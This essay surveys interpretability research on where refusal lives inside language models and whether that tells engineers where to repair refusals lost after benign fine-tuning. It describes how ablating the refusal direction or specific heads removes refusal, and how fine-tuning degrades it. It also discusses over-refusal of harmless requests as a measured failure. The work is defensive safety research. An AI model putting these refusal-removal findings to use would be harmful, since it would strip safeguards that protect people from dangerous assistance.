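# Whether knowing where refusal lives in a network tells you where to repair it

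## Refusal, the parts of a language model, and what counts as a repair

A language model refuses when it explicitly declines a request. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with violence, fraud and similar harms. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, have traced this behaviour to particular directions, layers, attention heads, neurons and expert subnetworks. Many proposals for restoring weakened refusals change the model in the same place where refusal was found. That may not be the right place for the repair, and experiments can check whether it is.

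*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of the problem. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, refuses a request for instructions on robbing a bank. After the researchers trained it further on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, it answered the same request with a numbered plan. When they instead gave it the same amount of training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it still refused.

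Suppose an engineer has to repair the Alpaca version while keeping what it gained from Alpaca. Aziz, Hanif and Koto found in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) that interfering with the middle layers of this same model, around layer 10 of 32, removes most of its refusals. The model has about eight billion adjustable numbers. Should the engineer change the ones in the middle layers?

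### The parts of the network

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes a probability for every possible next token. It writes an answer by adding one token to the text and repeating the computation. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods meant for changing models, sets out the standard vocabulary for how a model gets from the text to these probabilities.

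At each token the network carries a long list of numbers, a vector, which researchers call the residual stream. Every layer adds to it twice. If $x^{l}$ is the vector that enters layer $l$, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \text{Attention}(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{l,\text{mid}}).$$

The last vector, from which the network computes its next-token probabilities, is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of every attention and MLP block. The question "where is refusal?" makes sense because we can ask how much each term in this sum raised the probability that the answer begins with "I can't". The terms are not independent, though, because each block computes its output from what the earlier blocks have added.

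An attention block contains several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head selects earlier tokens and adds information from their vectors to the current token's vector. The word "bank" can affect the position where the answer starts only through attention. An MLP block (the survey's term is feed-forward network) handles one token at a time. Its first weight matrix compares the vector with thousands of patterns, and its second adds an output vector for each pattern that matches. Each pattern and its output vector together form a neuron.

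Some models replace a layer's single MLP block with many alternative ones, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) examines Sarvam-30B, a multilingual Indian model. It has 128 experts in all but one of its 19 layers and routes each token to six. Layers, heads, MLP blocks, neurons and experts are all components, meaning parts of the network that a researcher can single out.

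For repair, the most important distinction is between weights and activations. Weights are the numbers that training sets. They stay the same from one prompt to the next, and they are what a company ships. Activations, which include the residual stream, are the numbers the network computes from a particular prompt, and they last only until the run ends. An engineer can edit the weights, which changes them permanently, or steer the model by changing its activations as it runs, which has no effect once steering is switched off.

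Much of the evidence about where refusal is located concerns activations. But altering attention weights in layer 5 can disrupt an activation in layer 20, so even knowing exactly which activations carry refusal isn't enough to determine which weights to change.

### Training, and three ways refusal fails

A language model first learns to predict a very large body of text, and safety training comes afterwards. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes safety training as fine-tuning the model on harmful queries paired with refusals. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make the supplied answers $y$ more probable given the prompts $x$, by minimizing the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to $y$ given $x$.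 *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) counts fine-tuning as benign if the data contain neither harmful content nor demonstrations of refusal. With such data, nothing in the formula rewards the model for keeping the refusals it learned in safety training.

Customers often fine-tune with a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. The adapter leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and learns a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, so the model uses $W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The bank-robbery case used an adapter on the attention weights only. Deleting it would restore the old refusals but also discard the Alpaca training. The engineer knows which weights changed, but not which of those changes removed the refusals.

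Loss of this kind is common. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned eight chat models on five harmless datasets, producing 138 versions, and in 84 of them the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points. General instruction datasets caused most of the increase, while mathematics and medical exam questions usually had little effect. However, *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety after adapter training on GSM8K, a mathematics dataset, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model that kept its refusals in the other experiment. Results also vary by chance. Repeating one training run with different random seeds typically shifted harmful compliance by about 5 percentage points, and once by 26.

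Either of two faults can also cause a model to lose refusal. Harm recognition, the internal representation that a request is harmful, may be gone, or it may be intact while the model answers anyway. Cao and colleagues point out that these faults call for different repairs but can't be told apart by the refusal rate.

Refusal can vary by language even before a customer fine-tunes a model. Aziz and colleagues tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in languages with plenty of text on the web, such as English and Japanese, 78.9% in a middle group, and 43.9% in languages with little web text, such as Yoruba and Khmer. In the last group, the models declined only 9.8% of harmless prompts, so they had not simply stopped following instructions.

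The opposite failure is over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a routine question about stopping a program. Xue and colleagues trace such mistakes to the examples used in safety training. Harmful queries also contain harmless words and phrasings, and the model learns to refuse in response to those too. Repairing lost refusals with more training of the same sort risks increasing over-refusal.

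### What a repair must achieve, and how researchers measure it

A repair is an edit or a steering intervention that restores or strengthens refusal without causing much over-refusal or loss of ability. Engineers will usually also want it to keep working after later changes to the model.

Refusal is the share of harmful prompts the model declines. The crudest way to count refusals is to search answers for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry, but". *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared counting methods with human labels on answers to XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones resembling them. Phrase matching agreed with the human consensus on 90.0% of answers, and WildGuard, a trained classifier, agreed on 96.3%.

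Other researchers have a second language model judge the answers by written rules. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) counts a safety disclaimer followed by substantive instructions as compliance. Its judging model declined to rate 34 of 800 answers, so a person had to label them. Aziz and colleagues checked their automatic judge against people on 600 answers and found 92.5% agreement, though the judge tended to label answers as refusals when they were not. A difference of two or three points between rival repairs may therefore mean very little, particularly if different judges rated the answers.

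Many papers report a different quantity, the share of harmful prompts that draw an answer some classifier rates unsafe. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) rightly do not count the remaining prompts as refusals. Their refusal counter and the safety classifier Llama Guard disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 answers to harmful prompts. In 92% of those disagreements, the answer contained no refusal phrase but Llama Guard rated it safe.

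Some such answers lecture the user or offer a harmless alternative, while others misread the question or are gibberish. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) describes an audit of 200 Chinese and Hindi answers, all from smaller models, that a harmfulness judge had passed. Only 40.0% were genuine refusals, and 51.5% were language deflections or failures to produce a usable answer. A repair that only garbled the model's output would therefore score well on that measure.

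The mismatch is reversed in some recent models. OpenAI trained o3 to refuse, but it trained the later GPT-5 with what it calls safe completions, a method that assesses the content of the output. A model trained this way may give a safe partial answer that a refusal counter marks as a failure. A refusal count and a measure of output safety therefore can't replace each other. A study of where refusal is located needs the refusal count, because explicit refusal is the behaviour being studied.

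Over-refusal is the same count taken over harmless prompts. As *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) notes, refusal frequency alone cannot separate a well-calibrated model from one that is safe because it refuses too much. Aziz and colleagues combine the two rates into a selectivity score,

$$\Delta = (\text{refusal of harmful prompts}) - (\text{refusal of harmless prompts}).$$

A model that declines everything scores 100% on refusal and zero on $\Delta$. The three models above score about 34 points on $\Delta$ in the languages with little text. $\Delta$ depends heavily on the choice of harmless prompts, because recipe and travel questions will not reveal the fault that the Python question does.

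The harmful prompts also need updating. OpenAI moved to harder prompts modelled on real use because results on its older tests had become "relatively saturated". A test that nearly every model passes cannot show that a repair helped.

To measure whether a change affects a model's ability, researchers run standard tests before and after it. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ*, use MMLU for multiple-choice questions from many subjects, GSM8K for arithmetic reasoning, and IFEval for following explicit instructions. Edits that make a model refuse more harmful requests can also make it refuse more harmless ones. The paper therefore sets the strength of an edit to maximize refusal of harmful requests while keeping refusal of harmless ones under 10%, or under 15% for health and legal questions, where the two are harder to tell apart.

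Perplexity takes less compute to check, and measures how well the model predicts ordinary text. If the model gives the $i$-th of $N$ tokens probability $p_i$, perplexity is $\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log p_i\right)$. Sarvam-30B scores about 15, which is roughly the uncertainty of a choice among 15 equally likely tokens. An intervention that doubles perplexity has damaged the model's fluency, regardless of its effect on refusal.

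Researchers have not agreed on a test of durability. The natural one is to train the repaired model further, by several different amounts, and count refusals again after each. Lee and colleagues use between 5 and 100 harmful examples, with three random seeds for each amount. This shows how much further training a protection can withstand, which is more useful to an engineer than a single pass or fail. The test should also include training on harmless examples, which often weakens refusal.

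### From "refusal is here" to "repair it here"

The reasoning that would send the engineer to the middle layers has four premises.

1. Refusal has a location: a limited set of components or directions produces it.
2. Current methods find that location.
3. The weights found there are the best ones to change in order to restore refusal.
4. A change made there lasts.

People do infer where to repair safety from where it lives in a network, often openly. Kompella and Mahajan write that safety machinery, once precisely located, can be "repaired at its source". *SLDR* (2026) confines its recovery step after fine-tuning to a few layers that a scaling test identified as safety-sensitive. Lee and colleagues, who doubt the inference, observe that each new finding about where safety lives invites the same defence of protecting that place.

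The premises can fail independently. The network might have several routes that can each produce refusal, and a method could find one and miss the rest. Researchers usually locate refusal by disabling a component, or copying its state from one run into another, and checking whether refusals change. This can show that refusal depends on the component, but not that fine-tuning damaged it or that changing its weights will restore refusals. For example, the middle layers of the Alpaca model could be necessary for refusal and still be undamaged, with the fault somewhere after them.

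The word "best" in the third premise also requires a comparison with a matched control, which is the same intervention, of the same size, at a site that localization did not select. If the control restores refusal equally well, localization may have been accurate without helping the repair. The repair also may not last, because later training can cancel its effect by changing weights elsewhere in the network.

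The inference is still attractive for practical reasons. Kasliwal and colleagues edit under 5% of the model's parameters and produce an ordinary set of weights that runs at the same speed as the original, whereas steering would add computation to every answer. Confining the change should also limit side damage, because most of the model's abilities depend on weights the edit leaves unchanged. A second team can test the claim that refusal depends on the edited columns, and Kasliwal and colleagues expect a small, explicit edit to make audits and regression tests easy.

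How much the auditor gains depends on how accurately refusal has been located. Zhang and colleagues, who favour localized editing, warn that if the chosen weights miss the real mechanism, training may fall short, cause brittle side effects or shift the behaviour to other parts of the network. Kasliwal and colleagues concede that their method gives no complete causal account and that redundant pathways may remain. An auditor can verify that only 5% of the weights changed, but cannot use that to put a limit on what changed in the model's behaviour, because the residual stream carries the effect of an edit in layer 3 through every later layer.

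## Five things that "where refusal is" can mean

"Refusal is in layer 16" can be the conclusion of at least five different experiments, and these can disagree about the same model. Each one answers its own question:

1. Where can an observer read refusal? Researchers fit a linear probe, a simple classifier, to the network's states.
2. Where does restoring a state bring refusal back? Activation patching tests this by copying a state from one run into another.
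3. Where does removal abolish refusal? Ablation tests this.
4. Which weights carry refusal? Researchers transplant weights from a model that refuses into one that doesn't.
5. Where does changing the weights repair refusal? An edit sweep makes the same kind of edit at one site after another and counts refusals each time.

The engineer with the Alpaca model needs to know where changing the weights repairs refusal. But the finding about the middle layers came from an experiment that removed refusal.

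### Reading refusal from a state

A linear probe consists of a vector $w$ and a number $b$. Researchers fit them so that $w \cdot h + b$ is positive when the state $h$ comes from a harmful prompt and negative when it comes from a harmless one. They fit a probe at each layer and test it on new prompts. High accuracy at a layer means its state contains enough information to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

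A simpler method subtracts one average from another. Let $h^{(\ell)}(x)$ be the residual stream after layer $\ell$ at the last token of prompt $x$, and let $\mathcal{H}$ and $\mathcal{B}$ be sets of harmful and harmless prompts. The difference-in-means direction is

$$d^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{H}} h^{(\ell)}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{B}} h^{(\ell)}(x).$$

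*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this as its working definition of the refusal direction. Dividing $d^{(\ell)}$ by its length gives a unit vector $r$, and $h \cdot r$ is a prompt's coordinate along that direction. In a safety-trained model, the two sets of prompts differ both in harmfulness and in whether the model refuses them, so we can't tell from the formula which difference the direction represents. The direction will also reflect any consistent difference in wording between the two sets.

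A layer can contain readable information about whether a request is harmful, even if removing that information there has almost no effect on refusal. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, studied models that answer spoken requests. Their main model, Qwen2.5-Omni, attaches a speech front end to a 28-layer language model. At each of the four layers they tested, a random harmful prompt scored higher along the refusal direction than a random harmless one at least 99.7% of the time. Yet removing the direction at layer 8 barely changed the model's lean toward refusal, with about one seventieth of the effect of removing it at layer 16. Foo and Lee concede that their harmless prompts came from templates, which probably made the two groups easier to separate.

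Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the same gap for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents each of the model's internal states as a combination of a few features from a large set. The features that mattered most to a truthfulness probe overlapped by only about 12% with those that drove the model's answers. Removing shared features flipped up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for an equally large set that only the probe relied on and 1% for a random set. Cao and colleagues likewise interpret their own probe results for harmfulness as showing what a model's states carry, not what the model uses.

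### Restoring a state, and removing one

To find out what the model uses, a researcher has to intervene. Zhang and colleagues write the effect of an intervention as

$$\Delta F(o) = F\big(\mathrm{do}(o \leftarrow \tilde{o})\big) - F(o).$$

Here $o$ is an internal state, such as the output of one attention head, and $F$ is a number that measures the behaviour. $\mathrm{do}(o \leftarrow \tilde{o})$ means the researcher sets the state to $\tilde{o}$ and lets the rest of the network run. In activation patching, $\tilde{o}$ comes from a run on another prompt. In ablation, it is zero or an average.

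For refusal, $F$ is often a margin between two kinds of opening word. Foo and Lee compare the scores the model gives to openers such as "I'm" or "Sorry" with those it gives to openers such as "Sure" or "Here". If $z_t$ is the raw score, or logit, for token $t$ as the first word of the answer, and $\mathcal{R}$ and $\mathcal{C}$ are the two lists of openers, the margin is

$$G = \log \sum_{t \in \mathcal{R}} e^{z_t} - \log \sum_{t \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_t}.$$

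A researcher could save a state from the prompt "How do I rob a bank?" and paste it into the run for "How do I open a bank account?". If the model now refuses to explain how to open an account, that state was sufficient to produce refusal. The researcher could also copy a state from the account question into the run for the robbery question. If the model then stops refusing, refusal needed the state that the copy replaced. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that these two tests often pick out different components.

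They also point out that patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. In their example, pasting states from "The Louvre is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, while pasting states from an Italian version of the sentence shows where it handles the language. Patching between the two bank questions would find components that respond to robbery, but not components that respond in the same way to any question about banks.

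Ablation can remove a whole component or only a direction. Removing the direction $r$ from a state means subtracting the part that lies along it:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot r)\, r.$$

When Foo and Lee did this at layer 16 of Qwen2.5-Omni and rescaled the result to its original length, the average margin on harmful requests fell from 6.85 to −0.25. Removing random directions changed the margin by at most 0.02. When they put each prompt's original coordinate back, they recovered 95% of the loss. Removal and restoration together are better evidence than either test alone. The standard in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, is evidence of this kind, in which restoring a state brings the behaviour back, removing it destroys the behaviour, and the effect holds on examples not used in the search.

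Even so, much of the drop depended on the choice of harmless prompts. When Foo and Lee refitted the direction using naturally worded harmless questions, removing it lowered the margin by 1.79 instead of 7.10. The margin is also only a stand-in for refusal. Removing the direction lowered it by similarly large amounts in two audio models, Qwen2.5-Omni and DeSTA2.5, but turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers and none of DeSTA2.5's.

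Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which do little until another head stops working and then take over part of its function. In one experiment they cite, backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so only 30% was visible. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) offers a different explanation for some of these cases. Certain heads always counteract a main component, and do so more strongly when its effect is stronger. Removing the main component also weakens this counteraction, so the total changes less than expected even though no backup has taken over.

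Foo and Lee may have seen something similar. Removing the direction at layer 8 alone had little effect, but removing the directions at layers 8 through 15 together lowered the margin by 6.01. Layer 15 alone has a large effect, so they claim only that the margin depends on a band of layers, not that they found self-repair. Their claim leaves open where the network computes refusal.

### Transplanting weights and trying repairs

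Everything so far concerns activations. To look for refusal in the weights, researchers can take two models with the same architecture, only one of which refuses, and copy chosen weights from the refusing model into the other.

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, did this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and a safety-trained version of it, RealSafe-R1-7B. They collected 100 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the original answered. Copying all the MLP weights from the safety-trained model into the original made it refuse 61 of them, while copying all the attention weights made it refuse 8. Copying the MLP weights also transferred some over-refusal, since the resulting model refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts that the safety-trained model had wrongly refused.

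Zong and colleagues conclude that MLP weights carry most of the refusal that can be transferred. That may be right, but their comparison doesn't control for the number of weights copied. In this architecture the MLP blocks contain about seven times as many weights as the attention blocks, and the two transplants produced roughly the same number of refusals per copied weight. A fairer test would copy equal numbers of weights from each.

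Their results also make it hard to assign each group of weights a fixed share of refusal. They divided the MLP blocks into seven groups of four layers and copied them one group at a time. Layers 8 to 11 produced the most refusals of any group copied alone, with 13. Adding groups in the most favourable order raised the total to 64 after six groups, and adding the last one lowered it to 61. On a separate set of 30 prompts, adding the last group reduced refusals from 24 to 19. The benefit of copying a group evidently depends on which others have already been copied.

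An edit sweep tests repairs to the damaged model one site at a time. The researcher makes an edit of a fixed size at one site, measures refusal, over-refusal and ability, then starts again from the damaged model at the next site. The sweep includes sites that localization did not select, and the edits there serve as matched controls. It takes a lot of compute if each edit requires training, but it directly compares the engineer's options.

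### A toy model with three components

A toy model shows how these experiments can give different results. Components A and B each add 2 to a refusal score when the prompt is harmful and 0 when it is harmless. The model refuses at a score of 1.5 or more. A later component, C, does nothing at first, so harmful prompts score 4 and harmless prompts score 0.

Suppose fine-tuning then makes C subtract 3 from every score. A harmful prompt now scores $2 + 2 - 3 = 1$, and the model answers it. The table shows the result of each experiment.

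| Question | Experiment | Components it picks out |
|---|---|---|
| Where can an observer read refusal? | Compare each component's output on harmful and harmless prompts in the clean model | A and B |
| Where does restoring a state bring it back? | In the clean model, copy one output from a harmful run into a harmless run | A or B |
| Where does removal abolish it? | Remove components from the clean model | Neither A nor B alone, but both together |
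| Which weights carry it? | Copy one component's weights from the clean model into the damaged one | C |
| Where does changing the weights repair it? | Change one component's output by 1 in the damaged model | A, B or C |

Removing only A or only B from the clean model leaves a score of 2, so the model still refuses. Removing both brings the score to 0. A researcher who removed one component at a time and counted refusals would conclude that neither mattered. But copying A's output from a harmful run into a harmless one raises the score from 0 to 2 and produces a refusal.

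Heimersheim and Nanda describe this arrangement as an OR gate, because either part is enough. If the threshold were 3, the model would need both parts, as in an AND gate. Removing either part would then stop refusal, and restoring only one would do nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend a continuous measure when exploring a network, partly because counts don't show changes that fail to cross a threshold. In the toy model, removing A cuts the score from 4 to 2, but the number of refusals stays the same.

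A map of the clean model does not show C, because C did nothing there. A probe of the final score does not reveal the fault either. In the damaged model, harmful prompts score 1 and harmless ones score −3, so a probe can separate them perfectly even though the model refuses none of them.

Even the question about weights has two answers, depending on which models the researcher compares. Copying weights from the clean model into the damaged one picks out C. But suppose A and B added nothing before safety training. Copying A's weights from the clean model into the model from before safety training would then give a score of 2 and make it refuse. Comparing models from before and after safety training, as Zong and colleagues did, would therefore pick out A and B. It would miss the engineer's damage, which came after safety training.

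Several repairs restore refusal, including halving C's effect, which gives $4 - 1.5 = 2.5$, and raising A's contribution to 3, which gives $3 + 2 - 3 = 2$. If the edits have to be the same size, changing any one of the three components by 1 in the right direction gives exactly 2, so by this measure knowing that C caused the damage doesn't help the engineer. It could even mislead, since C may also contain what the customer wanted from the fine-tuning, in which case strengthening A would do less harm. However, halving C leaves a larger margin above the threshold.

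Real networks have components that work somewhat like C. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found attention heads that suppress refusal in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Removing 3% of these heads reduced the probability of harmful output to below 10%. A search for components that promote refusal would have missed them.

### From a visible state to the weights that produced it

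An engineer who relies on a map of activations can also change the wrong weights. A state copied from layer 16 into another run includes the effects of all the earlier layers, so copying it doesn't show which weights produced those effects.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the combination and raises the score for "Prize". If a researcher replaces the prompt with random words and restores only the neuron's output from the original run, the model predicts "Prize" again. Restoring only the head's output doesn't work, because the word "Peace" is still missing. Patching therefore identifies the neuron, even though the neuron wouldn't have responded if the head had failed. If fine-tuning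 had damaged the head but left the neuron's weights intact, restoring the neuron's output would still bring "Prize" back.

*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method to separate these cases. It compares a base model with a further-trained version on the same prompt, then copies the weights of one attention head or MLP neuron from the trained model into the base model. If this reproduces part of the trained model's internal state, the component's own weights contribute to the difference between the models.

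They tested the method on instruction following rather than refusal. Their six tasks included writing only in capitals and avoiding commas. For each task they averaged the difference between the trained model's states with and without the instruction, which gave a direction $v$ much like the difference-in-means direction above. They chose the layer where adding $v$ to the base model best restored the behaviour. Let $F_a(M)$ be the similarity between model $M$'s state at that layer and $v$. The score of component $c$ is then

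$$E_w(c) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{F_a(M_{\text{base}}^{\,c \leftarrow \text{trained}}) - F_a(M_{\text{base}})}{F_a(M_{\text{trained}}) - F_a(M_{\text{base}})}\right],$$

averaged over prompts $x$. A score of 0.2 means that one component's weights close a fifth of the gap. For comparison, Sun and colleagues also ran activation patching between the same two models, copying the component's output instead of its weights and using the same scale.

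The main experiments used Llama-3.2-3B, with further tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B. On the capitals task, activation patching selected mostly attention heads in the middle layers. Weight patching selected mostly neurons in early layers, and the two lists overlapped little.

Sun and colleagues then tested whether the difference mattered. Removing a few of the middle-layer heads sharply reduced the model's ability to follow the instruction, but restoring those heads in the base model recovered little of it. Removing the early neurons reduced that ability more, and restoring them recovered more of it. The middle-layer heads also attended much more to the words of the instruction than the same heads in the base model did. This fits the interpretation that early neurons produce the signal and middle-layer heads collect it and pass it on.

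They also traced backwards from the 20 heads that activation patching ranked highest to find the neurons that feed into them. In the 3B model, these neurons overlapped with those found by weight patching by 35% on average across the heads, and by 54% for the best-matching head. The two methods seem to have found different stages of one mechanism, although the overlap is far from complete.

If refusal has the same structure, an engineer who finds that it depends on middle-layer states should also look for the fault in earlier weights. Results from two 28-layer Qwen models weakly support this. Foo and Lee found that refusal depended most on states at layers 15 to 18, while Zong and colleagues' most effective MLP transplant covered layers 8 to 11. But the two studies used different models and prompts, and the transplant at layers 20 to 23 did nearly as well, with 11 refusals compared with 13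 for layers 8 to 11.

Weight patching has practical limits too. Testing every neuron in the 3B model took about 25 hours on three graphics cards, and the 13B model took about 20 days. A faster version estimates the effect of a transplant by multiplying each weight's change by the sensitivity of $F_a$ to that weight, and adding up the products:

$$\sum_{p \in c} \Delta\theta_p \, \frac{\partial F_a}{\partial \theta_p}.$$

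This screen takes seconds. Its list of the 1,000 most important neurons shared 80% of its entries with the exact list in the 3B model, but only 49% in the 13B model. In a large model, the screen could therefore miss about half of the neurons that an exact search would rank in the top 1,000.

The method also requires a second model that has the behaviour, and our engineer has the original Llama. But copying components back from it would discard Alpaca training, as deleting the adapter would, so the transplant can help find the damage without being a good repair.

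### Why a successful edit is weak evidence

Wang and Veitch conclude in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) that an edit that restores refusal at the located site provides very little evidence that the localization was right.

An edit that succeeds at the chosen site supports the localization only if editing other sites would probably have failed. Testing this requires trying other sites with the best edit available for each, because a clumsy edit might fail even at a good site.

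Wang and Veitch tested this on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. Using an earlier method called inference-time intervention, they trained a probe on every head and selected the 16 whose outputs best separated true from false answers. The method then adds a fixed vector to each selected head's output while the model writes. They compared this with applying the same intervention to 16 randomly chosen heads, repeating the random choice 16 times. Intervening on the selected heads gave a much higher score for truthfulness multiplied by informativeness ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$). Most readers would take that as good evidence that truthfulness was in those heads.

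But the original method computes its vectors from the same activations that it uses to choose the heads. Heads with poor probe accuracy therefore also tend to get poor vectors. Wang and Veitch replaced the fixed vectors with trained ones. They fine-tuned a small correction to make true answers more probable relative to false ones, while allowing it to write only through a chosen set of heads $S$:

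$$r^{\ell+1}_{\text{edited}} = r^{\ell+1} + (a^{\ell} \cdot o^{\ell}) \sum_{h \in S} W^{\ell}_h\, b^{\ell}_h.$$

In this equation, $r^{\ell+1}$ is the residual stream without the correction, $o^{\ell}$ contains the outputs of all the heads in layer $\ell$, and $W^{\ell}_h$ is the matrix through which head $h$ writes to the residual stream. Training determines both $b^{\ell}_h$, which is the change at each chosen head, and $a^{\ell}$, which controls how strongly the correction applies to a given state.

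With trained edits, the 16 selected heads did about as well as a correction spread over all the heads. Random sets of 16, the same ones that had looked useless in the first comparison, often did just as well. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five matched the full correction, and none of those five had high probe accuracy.

A successful edit at one head is weak evidence that the head is the true location. As a rough estimate, suppose that exactly one of the 1,024 heads is the true location and that the best edit there always works. If the best edit also works at 5 in 24 of the other heads, success at a head raises the chance that it is the true location from 1 in 1,024 to about 1 in 214. Success with a set of 16 heads is even weaker evidence, because randomly chosen sets often succeed too.

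The experiment is limited because the term $a^{\ell} \cdot o^{\ell}$ reads from every head in the layer, so an edit that writes through one head can still use information from the other 31. A single head may be a good place to insert a correction without containing all the information the correction needs. The sites were also unequal, with 19 of the 24 single heads falling short. The 16 selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which measure the probabilities of fixed answers rather than what the model writes.

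Wang and Veitch conclude that edits alone cannot provide evidence for localization, but they tested only one behaviour in one fairly small model. Their experiment supports the narrower claim that a successful edit is little evidence of localization until matched control edits, optimized with equal effort, have failed. They cite a similar finding for stored facts by Hase and colleagues, who showed that causal tracing did not indicate which layer was best to edit.

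If many sites can support a good repair, an engineer may not need to find the source of the damage. But the choice of site can still matter for refusal. Kasliwal and colleagues compared edits at the site they had located with edits to a matched set of parameters, and concluded that the located edits were selective because the site had been chosen by its causal effect. Probably fewer sites are suitable for making a model refuse only particular categories of harm than for making it more truthful in general.

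## Recognising harm and refusing are separate computations

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to represent the request as harmful and then turn that representation into words such as "I can't". The difference-in-means direction mixes these two steps. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated them by comparing the network's states at two tokens near the end of the prompt.

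### Two tokens and two directions

A chat model receives each request in a template that adds formatting tokens after the user's last word. The model computes the first word of its answer at the last of these tokens. Zhao and colleagues noticed that a model may stop refusing a request if these tokens are missing. Since the request itself is unchanged, some of the computation behind refusal seems to happen at the template tokens.

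They compared the last token of the request with the last token of the template in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models. To separate harmfulness from refusal they needed exceptions, so they collected harmful requests that the models answered and harmless ones that the models refused. Let $\mu_R$ be the average state over refused harmful requests and $\mu_A$ the average over answered harmless ones. One of their measures for a state $h$ is

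$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_R) - \cos(h, \mu_A),$$

which is higher when $h$ looks more like a refused harmful request. At the request's last token, the exceptions grouped by harmfulness. Harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to the other harmless ones. At the template's last token they grouped by what the model did. Zhao and colleagues also checked neighbouring tokens, and only the request's last token sorted both kinds of exception by harmfulness in every model.

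They then computed two directions. The harmfulness direction is the difference between the average states for harmful and harmless requests, taken at the request's last token. The refusal direction is the difference between the average states for refused and accepted requests, taken at the template's last token. In Llama 2 the cosine between the two is only about 0.1, so they are nearly at right angles. The harmfulness direction also varies more across categories of harm than the refusal direction does.

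Zhao and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for the grouping. The template token might also represent harmfulness, but wrongly. If the model misclassified a harmful request as harmless, it would answer the request, and the request's state would be grouped with the harmless ones. They had to intervene to rule this out.

### The reply-inversion test

Ordinary steering doesn't settle the matter, because adding either direction to the states of a harmless request makes the model refuse it. Zhao and colleagues therefore changed the question so that the two directions should produce opposite words. They described a user's request, asked whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Their slides give these examples:

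| Steering | User wants to make a cake | User wants to make a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | Certainly |
| Harmfulness direction, added for the cake and subtracted for the bomb | Certainly | No |
| Refusal direction added | No | No |

The harmfulness direction changed the model's judgement in both cases. The bomb example is more informative about the refusal direction, because a direction with no effect would also have left the cake answer at "No". If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it should have kept the bomb answer at "Certainly". Instead, it pushed the model towards a negative word, even though that word now meant a bomb was harmless.

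However, "No" answers the question, and a model that refused would decline to answer it. So the test supports the claim that the refusal direction promotes refusal-like words, but doesn't show that the direction represents a decision to decline.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, repeated the test on two other models. Adding the harm direction reversed 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it reversed 23% at first, but none in a repeat that matched the strength of the steering and included random directions as a control. Our engineer has to repair the Llama model, where the causal evidence for a separate harmfulness direction is weakest.

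### Harm recognition after fine-tuning

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests, and the models' states at the request's last token still grouped by harmfulness much as before. They used this result to build a detector called Latent Guard, which classifies a request by the group its state is closer to. On harmful requests phrased persuasively, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time using Qwen2's states, compared with 17.8% for the safety classifier Llama Guard 3.

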